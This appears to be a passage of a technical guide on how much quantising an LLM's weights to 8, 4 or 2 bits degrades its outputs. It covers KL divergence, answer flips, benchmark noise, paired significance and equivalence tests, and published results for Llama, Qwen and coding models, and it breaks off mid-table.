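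The maximum is less reliable because it depends on one token. Unsloth changed its method in March 2026 partly to lower it, and for one 4-bit file the maximum fell from 5.894 to 2.877 while the file grew from 19.2 to 20.7 GB. By the same reasoning, the quantised model's probability for a token that the original was nearly sure to choose would have risen from 0.3% to about 6% at the worst position. That is still a bad error, but the maximum matters less than the 99.9th percentile for most work because errors that large are rarer.

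### The text used for the test

Drift depends heavily on the input text. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared 53 files from four uploaders with the BF16 original on about 250,000 tokens in six categories. Long documents and text in non-Latin scripts drifted most at every file size. Even the 8-bit file had a KL divergence of 0.466 on long documents and 0.222 on non-Latin scripts, against 0.078 on tool calls and 0.069 on science questions. A test on English Wikipedia is therefore a poor guide to how far a model's outputs will drift on Japanese contracts.

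KL divergences are only comparable when they come from the same text and the same tool, so these values can't be compared with the earlier table, where 0.445 belonged to a 2-bit file. An 8-bit Gemma is very unlikely to be that badly damaged. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* explains that it uses whole conversations of up to about 30,000 tokens and compares the 40 most probable tokens at each position of the prompt. The prompt includes the user's messages, which a chat model doesn't normally have to write, so its probabilities there may be less stable. The long documents also differ from the other categories in both content and length, so the test does not separate the effects of the two.

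The calibration text matters too. llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B include files made with and without an importance matrix computed from Wikipedia text. With the matrix, the KL divergence fell from 0.445 to 0.332 for the Q2_K file and from 0.031 to 0.028 for the Q4_K_M file. But the test text also came from Wikipedia, so some of the gain may be overfitting that won't carry over to code or conversation.

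Most testers use Wikipedia text much like the passages that most makers calibrate on, so the problem is widespread. Unsloth calibrates some of its files on chats instead, and says this is why they have higher perplexity. Unsloth has an interest in that explanation, but whether or not it is right, testers should use text that resembles the intended work and that no maker in the comparison used for calibration.

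### From one token to thirty-two

All these figures come from existing text. At each position, both models receive that text's earlier tokens, whatever they would have chosen themselves. When a model writes its own answer, each token it picks becomes part of its input, so once the quantised model picks a different token from the original model, the two are continuing different texts.

Small differences compound over a sequence of tokens. If the quantised model chose the same token as the original at 95% of positions, and each match were independent of the others, the chance of 32 matches in a row would be 0.95³², or 19%. At 90% agreement it would be 3%.

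Unsloth ran 300 prompts through the BF16 original of Qwen3.8 27B and each quantised copy. The prompts were not in its calibration data and came from coding and command-line benchmarks, mathematics competitions, long documents and non-Latin text. Each model wrote 32 tokens per prompt, always picking the most probable next token. The score appears to be the share of prompts on which all 32 tokens match the original's. Unsloth reports about 25% for its larger 2-bit file, UD-Q2_K_XL, and under 8 to 10% for a smaller one, UD-IQ2_S. With 300 prompts, chance alone would move a score of 25% by 2 or 3 points, so it does not explain the gap between the two files.

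Unsloth warns that below that point the model often loops, fails to call tools, and may return nothing with reasoning turned off. Top-1 agreement was a poor indicator of these problems. Unsloth reports 77% top-1 agreement for a file that matched on only 8% of the prompts.

Independence is only a rough assumption, though. At 77% agreement, it implies that 0.02% of the continuations would match, but 8% did. Disagreements cluster because some prompts have an almost forced continuation, while others allow many reasonable openings. The 77% and 8% figures also come from different texts.

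The quantised model may write "we need to" where the original wrote "we have to" and still reach the same answer, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. By the same arithmetic, even the BF16 and FP16 versions of Llama 3 8B would write an identical 1,000-token answer only about 7% of the time. The 32-token test is most useful for spotting a sudden drop between two file sizes.

Unsloth makes the files it tests here, chose the prompts and designed the measure. It advertises a lead of more than 10 points in top-1 agreement over every other maker's files of the same size, mainly among the smallest files. tooltd's table is a partial check, since its author makes competing files and still called Unsloth's new ones the best value. The lead was much smaller at around 4 bits, where Unsloth's new IQ4_XS file reached 94.0% and tooltd's own file of almost the same size reached 92.8%.

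### Flips

Benchmark scores can hide drift in the same way perplexity does. Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the 4-bit copy gets 5 of those wrong but 5 others right. Both score 70%, yet 10 answers have changed between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips.

"Accuracy is Not All You Need" compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with 8-bit and 4-bit copies on ten sets of tasks. Most copies scored within a point of the original, yet every method but one flipped a sizeable share of the answers. Harder tasks had more flips. On GSM8K, which requires reasoning through several steps, 8-bit and 4-bit copies made with one method flipped 12 to 30% of answers. The 4-bit copies flipped 8 to 16% on MMLU, depending on the model, and 3 to 6% on PIQA, which has easier questions about everyday physical situations.

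Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a model can go wrong in more ways than it can go right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices of answer. On MMLU, the 16-bit Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantisation is more likely to change an answer when the margin is small, so wrong answers change more often. One 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

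If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, those rates would turn 3 right answers wrong and change about 5 wrong ones. With four options per question, perhaps 2 of those 5 would become correct. The score would fall by about a point, although about 5 answers had flipped between right and wrong.

KL divergence is a good predictor of how many answers will change. Across the copies that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU, its rank correlation with the share of flips was 0.981, where 1 means that both rank the copies in the same order. Whether those changes add up to a loss needs a separate test, which the next section covers.

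### Whether a lower KL divergence means a better file

People who compare quantised files online often rank them by KL divergence and recommend the file with the lowest value at each size. *G²PTQ* (2026) argues that KL divergence is more dependable than benchmark scores at 4 bits, because the losses there are often smaller than the noise in the scores. Helcig and colleagues found that, across seven models, scores fell roughly in proportion to KL divergence when the quantised versions stayed close to their originals.

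*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking on 28 files of Qwen3.6 35B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-weight coding model. The study also ran each file on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and tool use. Across all the files, higher KL divergence went with a lower average score (rank correlation −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the files closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Devstral. Perplexity, top-1 agreement, longer windows and other test texts did no better.

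KL divergence predicted how many answers would flip between right and wrong, but gave little indication of whether the flips would be gains (wrong to right) or losses (right to wrong). The change in a copy's score depends on both, since it equals gains minus losses, divided by the number of questions. On 200 questions, a copy with 5 gains and 5 losses keeps the original's score, while one with 16 gains and 14 losses scores one percentage point higher, despite having changed three times as many answers.

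Three things weaken this result somewhat. Nikolić and colleagues defined the "closest" group as the files below the KL divergence at which the correlation stopped being significant, so the weak correlation within that group is partly a result of how they chose it. The groups had only 17 and 16 files, too few to rule out a modest relationship. Several of the researchers work for ByteShape, which makes quantised files, including one in the study with a higher KL divergence than the rival files they compared it with.

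Still, the main finding is plausible, because the differences in score between good files are small and partly random. The group extended to a KL divergence of 0.064 for Qwen3.6 35B and 0.027 for Devstral. The difference between 0.0192 and 0.0096 for two Q4_K_M files of Qwen3.5 35B is therefore weak evidence that one gives better answers. However, a divergence ten times higher than that of other files of the same model, measured on the same text, is a good reason to reject a file.

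But even badly drifted files can come out in the wrong order. MiniMax-M2.5 is a model with 230 billion weights, and Marie tested several of its quantised copies on 750 questions. Unsloth's 2-bit file did better on coding and knowledge questions than a 3-bit file from another maker, AesSedai, that was 11 GB larger. On Wikipedia-style measures the order was reversed. Unsloth's file had a KL divergence of 0.355 and a perplexity of 9.03, against 0.244 and 8.28 for AesSedai's. (Unsloth's article prints the two measures under each other's names, but the listing in QuantPasture's *MiniMax M2.5 GGUF* has the right labels for the 3-bit file.)

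Both quantised files were far from the original model. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M2.5* reports a score of about 65% for Unsloth's own file, some 9 points below the full-precision model. The coding part had only 100 problems, so a few lucky answers could have decided its result. Unsloth has an interest in the outcome because it made the winning file. Elsewhere in its documentation, it calls KL divergence one of the gold standards for reporting quantisation errors. But Marie, who ran the tests independently, concludes that neither perplexity nor KL divergence is enough, and that testers should make quantised models write full answers to hard questions.

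## Scoring tasks and telling a real loss from noise

Testing a 4-bit model on full answers takes hours of graphics-card time, and much of it is wasted if both the 4-bit model and the original always get the questions right or always get them wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 only sometimes. Slight damage to the weights would show up mainly in those 16, where a small change can alter the outcome.

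### Choosing tasks that can show a loss

Whether a question is too easy depends on the model. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them five times out of five, but a 27-billion-weight model might still struggle with them. The tester therefore has to run the original model first. A mid-range score suggests that the test can reveal a loss but doesn't prove it, since the model would also score 50% on a test of half trivial and half impossible questions, which would hide almost any loss. Running the original model several times shows how many questions it solves only some of the time.

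*Compress and Forget* (2026) measured how well quantised models recall facts among distractors. It ran its main statistical test for each model at the difficulty level where that model was furthest from both a perfect score and complete failure.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to change between the original model and the 4-bit copy. They cut MMLU Pro by almost half and kept most of the questions whose results changed. The remaining questions show a larger loss in points with a proportionally larger margin of error, so the evidence is about as strong for about half the computing time. The tester has to choose the questions using only the original model's behaviour, because choosing ones the 4-bit copy has already failed would bias the test towards showing a loss.

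The measured loss also depends on the form of the answer. In Kurt's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest 3-bit file lost 9.3 points on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, and 0.6 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. An error in written working can make every later step wrong, while a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option still scores highest.

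Tasks with more steps give a quantized model more chances to make an error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had a stronger model rate answers from 1 to 7. A 3-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. Testing only the word problems would have made the loss look negligible.

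Tasks also have to be long enough to fill the user's context window. Qwen3.8 27B needs about 8,000 tokens for a GPQA question and, according to Migdał, about 4,000 for one from IFBench, a test of following instructions, so neither can test the effect of a 64k window. The simplest check is to log the largest context each task reaches when the original model runs with the long window. If no task goes beyond 30,000 tokens, a 64k window will give the same score as a 128k one, even if it would hurt performance on longer tasks.

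### Scoring loops, timeouts and cut-off answers

A reply that loops, runs out of time or hits the output limit should count as wrong and stay in the total for both the original model and the 4-bit copy, because the user gets no answer. In an invented example, the original gets 165 of 200 questions right, while the copy gets 160 right and 30 wrong and loops on the other 10. Counting the loops as wrong gives the copy 80%, against 82.5% for the original. Leaving them out gives the copy 160 of 190, or 84.2%, which makes it look better than the original.

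The log should record why each attempt failed. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a 24 GB card. Fixed rules in the harness stopped an attempt after the same tool call had failed eight times, or after 20 repetitions of a valid call that made no progress. They put cut-off replies in a separate category from wrong answers.

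Separate categories help because the remedies differ. If the model is still making progress when it reaches the limit, the limit is too low, and the tester should raise it and rerun both versions. A higher limit rarely helps a model that is stuck. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), a heavily pruned model solved none of the 45 problems on which it reached a 32,000-token limit.

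The tester also needs to count the original model's loops. *SEER* (2025) found that an uncompressed reasoning model looped on 2,755 of 5,000 problems in APPS, a coding test, so a tester who counted only the copy's loops could blame quantisation for loops that the original produces too. The evidence on whether low precision adds loops is mixed. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found many more in 2-bit copies of Qwen3 8B and 32B, whereas *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* found no extra ones on 120 problems when precision dropped from 4 bits to 2. The models and quantising methods differed, so the tester has to measure the rate for the specific file being tested.

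A model sometimes states an answer and then falls into a loop. A scorer that searches the text for an answer would mark some of these replies right, while one that requires a finished reply would mark them all wrong. Either rule is defensible if the tester chooses it beforehand and applies it to both versions of the model.

The tester should rerun tasks that fail because the test machine crashed, since the model didn't cause those failures. Anthropic found that up to 6% of Terminal-Bench tasks were failing this way in its own set-up.

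Scores also don't measure the extra work that a damaged model may need to reach the same answer. Migdał found that the 2-bit file produced longer output on tasks that both versions had solved. The number of turns stayed the same, so the extra text was within each turn. Limiting the comparison to these tasks is sensible because failed attempts often run to the limit and inflate the average, but it leaves out the hardest tasks, where the extra work may be greatest.

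### How wide the error is

A test's questions are a sample of the many that its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for the uncertainty, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

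| Test | Questions | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 70% | ±9.5 points |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 164 | 50% | ±7.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 30% | ±4.0 points |

The formula is less accurate near 0% and 100%, so Migdał used a variant called the Wilson interval, which behaves better there.

It also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong at once. Accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Someone who writes 20 questions about each of five long documents has much closer to five independent results than to 100.

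### Comparing question by question

These margins are too wide for judging the difference between two versions of the same model. Both versions answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. The following invented results for 1,000 questions show how to use this overlap when comparing versions.

| | 4-bit right | 4-bit wrong |
|---|---|---|
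| BF16 right | 780 | 40 |
| BF16 wrong | 30 | 150 |

BF16 scores 82.0% and the 4-bit copy 81.0%, a loss of 1.0 point. The two versions differ on 70 questions, so 7% of the answers flipped. With 40 losses and 30 gains, the standard error of the difference is:

√((40 + 30) / 1,000 − ((40 − 30) / 1,000)²) / √1,000 = 0.0084, or 0.84 points

The 95% interval for the loss is 1.0 ± 1.6 points, or about −0.6 to 2.6. The results are consistent with a 4-bit copy anywhere from 0.6 points better than the original to 2.6 points worse. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions gives a standard error of 1.74 points and an interval from −2.4 to 4.4, about twice as wide.

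Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of this comparison, based on a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. If 4-bit weights did no harm on average, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Seventy tosses give 40 or more heads about 14% of the time, so 40 losses are unremarkable. The probability doesn't fall below the customary 5% until there are 43 losses against 27 gains, a drop of 1.6 points.

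With enough questions, the same test can detect very small losses. When Kübler and colleagues compressed the KV cache and the attention calculations of Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell by 0.79 points across several sets of questions. Chance alone would produce a result like that about once in 60,000 tries.

The comparison requires the result for every question, which many benchmark programs save but few reports publish. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that works with the widely used LM Evaluation Harness. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, also reads the harness's output and can account for groups of related questions.

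### How many questions a small loss takes

The flip rate f and the loss d that the tester wants to detect determine the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. Detecting a 1-point loss at the example's flip rate takes n = 7.85 × 0.07 / 0.01², or about 5,500 questions. An unpaired comparison would take about 24,000.

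| Answers flipped | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,500 | 1,400 | 220 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 470 |
| 25% | 19,600 | 4,900 | 790 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many questions. At 8,000 tokens of reasoning each, 5,500 questions come to 44 million tokens per version, or 39 days on a machine that produces 13 tokens a second. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions can reliably detect only losses of about 5 points or more, even at the 7% flip rate.

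Asking the same questions several times is the other way to gain precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers to a given question. Repetition reduces only the second. For two typical models on HumanEval, the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points to 8 with a paired comparison, and to between 2 and 4 when each model's repeated answers are also averaged. Wang finds that the answers contribute more of the noise on most tests, so repeating is usually worth the time.

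### Why the same test gives a different score twice

Most models run with some randomness when picking each token. Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen2.5 7B twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets the amount of randomness). The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 problems, so 22% of the results flipped without any quantisation. A tester should therefore run the original twice and count the flips. If 6% of the results flip, a 7% flip rate for the 4-bit copy is mostly ordinary randomness.

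On an agent test, a single early choice can decide the result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which one model tried to fix the same bug in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, but then one run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. They calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures don't account for variation due to the choice of tasks.

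The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). If two runs differed on 22% of its 89 tasks, as in Kaplan's test, one run of each version could reliably detect only a loss of at least about 14 points. Five runs of each would lower that threshold to about 6 points, provided the disagreements were all due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token. Miller advises against using this to reduce noise because it can make the score depend more heavily on which questions are in the test. A question that the model gets right 51% of the time becomes one it always gets right, while a question at 49% becomes one it always gets wrong. A temperature of zero can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE, a coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at its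 recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its scores varied just as much from run to run at both settings. García-Carrasco and colleagues stopped using a temperature of zero after some of their models got stuck repeating tool calls.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output may vary between runs, because adding the same numbers in a different order rounds them differently, which occasionally changes the top-ranked token. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this on two models that choose one option from a fixed list. On 2,400 questions, restarting the server, changing the program or changing how it grouped requests altered between 0 and 0.92% of the choices. Restarting llama.cpp altered none. Q4_K_M weights altered 5.8% of the smaller model's choices and 3.5% of the larger model's, well above that noise.

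Small differences have more chances to grow in long agent sessions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran Qwen2.5 7B at temperature zero on 80 sessions of tool use, sending one request at a time. llama.cpp normally reuses the cache for the part of a prompt that it has already processed. With cache reuse off, repeated runs matched token for token. With it on, 37.4% of sessions at 16 bits and 82.5% at Q4_K_M differed from the recomputed ones. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the changes went in both directions and had no detectable effect on the overall score.

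Testers who need repeatable output can turn off llama.cpp's `cache_prompt` setting for every request, though this slows the run somewhat. A run that repeats exactly is still only one sample, so getting the same score again does not make the first score more precise. A new version of the program could lead the same agent to act differently.

Anthropic found a 6-point gap between machine set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That gap came from extreme settings, but on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory still raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. It has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. On a home machine, alternating between the two versions of the model, instead of running one after the other, keeps a slow period from affecting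 only one of them.

### Testing against a tolerated loss

The paired test in the invented example found no significant difference, but the 4-bit copy could still be 2 points worse. Such a result often means only that the test was small, and fewer questions make a real loss even easier to miss. If a 4-bit file really scored 2 points lower and flipped 7% of answers, a test with 198 questions would miss the loss about four times in five.

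Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. Nobody making these claims stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or released the question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim.

The remedy is to choose a tolerated loss before the run and then test whether the real loss is smaller. The usual method checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance in both directions. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one at each end, each with a 5% risk of error. In the invented example, the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the 4-bit copy fails the test, but we can't conclude that it is worse than the original either. It would have passed with a tolerance of 3 points, which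 is why the tester has to choose before seeing the result. A tester who didn't choose a tolerance beforehand can still report that a loss above 2.4 points is unlikely.

Singh uses the disagreement seen in public results to calculate how many questions such a test needs. For a tolerance of 2 points, testing a typical compressed model takes 749 questions on GPQA and 2,164 on MMLU. MMLU is easier but needs more questions because compression flips 14% of its answers, compared with about 5% on GPQA. A tolerance of 1 point requires four times as many questions.

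Singh's question counts are large enough to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance. They are too small to show that the copy is neither worse nor better by more than the tolerance, because the confidence interval can then extend past the tolerance at either end. If the two models were equal, this two-sided test would have about a 60% chance of passing with Singh's counts, not the stated 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 1.4 times as many questions, roughly 1,040 on GPQA and 3,000 on MMLU.

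The tolerance is a practical choice. Someone deciding between a 4-bit file and a 5-bit one could ask how many points would justify giving up the extra context that the smaller file leaves room for. Kaplan set the tolerance at 0.3 on the seven-point scale because smaller differences had not been noticeable in pilot runs, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B passed on 220 prompts. Helcig and colleagues use the original model's run-to-run variation as the tolerance. This suits a model that people run with random sampling anyway, but it allows a larger loss when the test is noisy.

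A loss can also be both statistically significant and acceptable. If a 4-bit copy scored 0.5 points lower than the original on 20,000 questions, with 7% of answers flipped, the 95% interval for the loss would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. The copy would almost certainly be worse than the original, but a tester who had set a tolerance of 2 points could still use it.

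## What 4-bit weights cost on ordinary tasks

Well-made 4-bit versions of models with at least 7 billion weights usually score within about 2 points of the originals on short questions, a loss most testers would tolerate. Nearly all the much larger losses in published tests involve a very small model, a quantising method that didn't suit the model, or fewer than 4 bits.

### Short questions

In January 2026 Kurt tested his 13 llama.cpp file types of Llama 3.1 8B on five benchmarks. Besides GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU, he used IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids repeating common misconceptions. He made every file from the same 16-bit original with llama.cpp's own program and no importance matrix, so files made with one may do a little better.

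| File | GSM8K | HellaSwag | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 77.63 | 72.51 | 78.93 | 63.50 | 54.79 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 77.48 | 72.52 | 78.79 | 63.43 | 54.81 | 69.41 |
| Q5_K_M | 78.54 | 72.33 | 78.67 | 62.80 | 54.45 | 69.36 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.41 | 72.35 | 79.06 | 62.43 | 54.49 | 69.15 |
| Q4_0 | 75.66 | 71.88 | 77.46 | 62.20 | 52.68 | 67.98 |
| Q3_K_M | 73.16 | 73.41 | 77.19 | 62.01 | 54.56 | 68.07 |
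| Q3_K_S | 68.31 | 71.87 | 73.89 | 59.31 | 54.08 | 65.49 |

The Q4_K_M file lost 0.3 points on average. Q4_0, the older and simpler 4-bit format, lost 1.5 and scored below the original on all five benchmarks.

Many of the smaller differences could be chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and if 15% of the answers flipped, chance could move a copy's score by about 2 points in either direction. Every file of 4 bits or more scored within that range of the original, including a 5-bit file that beat it by 1.45 points. Kurt is cautious about such gains for the same reason.

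MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so it can detect smaller losses. Even if 14% of the answers flipped, chance would explain a difference of only about 0.6 points, so the 1.07-point loss for this model's Q4_K_M file is probably real. The loss also grows steadily as the K-format files use fewer bits, from 0.33 points for Q6_K to 0.70 for Q5_K_M, 1.07 for Q4_K_M and 1.49 for Q3_K_M.

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, tested one family of models at three sizes. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ and ran the models in vLLM. The table gives the models' average scores on seven older benchmarks, six harder ones, and HumanEval's programming problems. Scores on the harder set look low because the scoring subtracts what a model would get by guessing.

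| Model | Older tests, BF16 | 4-bit | Harder tests, BF16 | 4-bit | HumanEval, BF16 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 | 73.1 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4 | 84.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.8 | 86.8 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 |

The researchers chose their quantisation settings using the older tests, so the harder tests give a fairer estimate of the loss, about 0.5 to 1 point. They all work for Red Hat, which publishes quantised models, but their figure for the 8B model is close to Kurt's.

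The 4-bit copies gave similar answers to the originals in different words. By one measure of word overlap, the 8B copy's answers shared 58% of their words with the original's, and the 405B copy's shared 70%. A measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, stayed at 0.94 or above for all three sizes. A user comparing answers side by side will see many differences, but few affect whether the answer is right.

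Migdał extended this to a recent reasoning model, Qwen3.8 27B. He ran it on GPQA Diamond and IFBench at three levels of reasoning effort, comparing the BF16 original with 8-, 4- and 2-bit versions. On GPQA Diamond, scores barely changed down to 4 bits, and the 2-bit version scored a little lower. The benchmark has only 198 questions, though, so it could miss a loss of several points. On IFBench, the 4-bit and 2-bit versions both scored about as well as the original.

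### Coding and agent work

In Migdał's runs on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Q4_K_M matched both his own BF16 score and the one Qwen published. Rounding might be expected to lower scores more on agent tasks than on others, because an agent takes many steps and one bad step can ruin the rest. Migdał skipped the 8-bit file by accident, but expects it would have scored about the same as the other two.

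The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed. Migdał also reserved 98,000 tokens of context, well above the 64,000 or so he allows for a 24 GB card. His test therefore shows that the rounding did little harm when the window was long enough, but he did not test the shorter window that a home user with such a card would have.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared Q4_K_M with BF16 on three sizes of Qwen 3.5, using a 24 GB card. Their 15 tasks, such as cleaning a bus timetable feed or linking museums to the nearest stop, came from a data-engineering project on city transport. A program checked the files the agent produced. Each model attempted each task five times as an agent with tools, and five times in a single reply without tools.

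| Model | Agent, Q4_K_M | Agent, BF16 | Single reply, Q4_K_M | Single reply, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 10.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 77.3% | 69.3% | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0% | 81.3% | 28.0% | 33.3% |

The 4-bit version did better than the BF16 version as an agent at 2B and 4B, and worse at 9B. At 4B, it was 8 points ahead with tools but 8 points behind without them. None of the agent differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. For the 9B model, the 95% interval runs from a 10.7-point advantage for BF16 to an 8-point advantage for 4-bit. The study is good evidence against a huge loss, but 15 tasks are too few to establish that the two versions are equal.

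Giving the 4-bit 9B model tools raised its score from 28% to 80%. Storing its weights in 16 bits instead of 4 changed the score with tools by only about one point.

The two coding models in Afrin and colleagues' comparison of six 4-bit methods were CodeLlama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Their largest benchmark, BigCodeBench, has 1,140 Python tasks that require the model to combine several software libraries:

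| Version | CodeLlama 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 23% | 41% |
| AQLM | 27% | 41% |
| AWQ | 22% | 41% |
| GPTQ | 21% | 41% |
| Q4_K_M | 21% | 40% |
| BitsAndBytes (NF4) | 18% | 39% |
| QuIP# | 12% | 32% |

Five of the six methods kept Qwen2.5-Coder within 2 points of its original score. QuIP# lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 9 points and nearly halved CodeLlama's, and both drops were statistically significant. BitsAndBytes also significantly lowered CodeLlama's score, but not Qwen2.5-Coder's.

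The smaller benchmarks in the same study showed larger differences, but they are weaker evidence. On 53 Java tasks from a benchmark called McEval, the BitsAndBytes copy of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 60% and the original scored 45%. That 15-point gain is only 8 tasks and was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that quantising improved the model's coding.

Afrin and colleagues also ran the generated code through SonarCloud, which checks for bugs, security problems and needless complexity. It found no security problems introduced by the 4-bit copies. On one set of Python tasks, though, all six copies of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 38 to 64% more lines than the original. They wrote about as much as the original on BigCodeBench, so the increase may be specific to the first set.

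### Small models lose more

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six reasoning models. The team released llama.cpp files for five of them and tested each on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, IFEval and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. The table gives the averages. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights. 36B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion of its weights at a time.

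| Model | BF16 | Q8_0 | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36B-A4B | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 32B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| 7B | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| 3.7B | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| 0.9B | 58.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 53.5 |

Compared with BF16, the two largest models lost nothing at 4 bits, the 7B model lost 2.1 points, and the two smallest lost 6.9 and 5.3. The BF16 scores come from the original weights rather than a llama.cpp file, so a difference between programs may explain part of the gap. Using the 8-bit file as the baseline avoids this problem and gives 4-bit losses of 2.4 points at 7B, 5.1 at 3.7B and 4.4 at 0.9B.

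Nearly all of the 3.7B model's loss occurs between 5 bits and 4. The model has about 5 billion weights, including its large vocabulary tables, so a Q5_K_M file would be only around 0.5 GB larger than the Q4_K_M one. For a model this small, gaining 5.5 points is worth the extra 0.5 GB.

Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (2025), found the same pattern in the Llama family, with larger losses in the smallest model. On six older benchmarks, 4-bit AWQ lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 70B by 0.1 points, Llama 3.1 8B by 1.8, Llama 3.2 3B by 1.7 and Llama 3.2 1B by 5.7. GPTQ lowered the 1B model's average by 10.1 points and its GSM8K score from 33.4 to 8.0. An 8-bit floating-point copy of the same model lost less than 0.1 points on average and takes up only about 1 GB.

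This is probably because a small model has fewer weights over which rounding errors can average out. Its top answers also lead the alternatives by smaller margins, so rounding errors change them more easily.

The size effect is only a tendency. The 4-bit copy of Qwen 3.5 4B did at least as well as its original in García-Carrasco and colleagues' agent test, while the 4-bit copy of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model did much worse than its original. The two studies used different families of models and different tasks, so the result for one small model may not hold for another.

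### The method can do more harm than the bit width

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, wanted to know whether a model can tell that its own weights have been rounded. To check how damaged their models were, they tested each copy on MMLU Pro and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning puzzles. They used no separate reasoning phase. Gemma 3 27B gave these changes in points from its 16-bit score:

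| Method | BBH, 8-bit | BBH, 4-bit | MMLU Pro, 8-bit | MMLU Pro, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Plain rounding | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −4.9 |
| AWQ | −23.1 | −22.7 | −18.8 | −25.5 |

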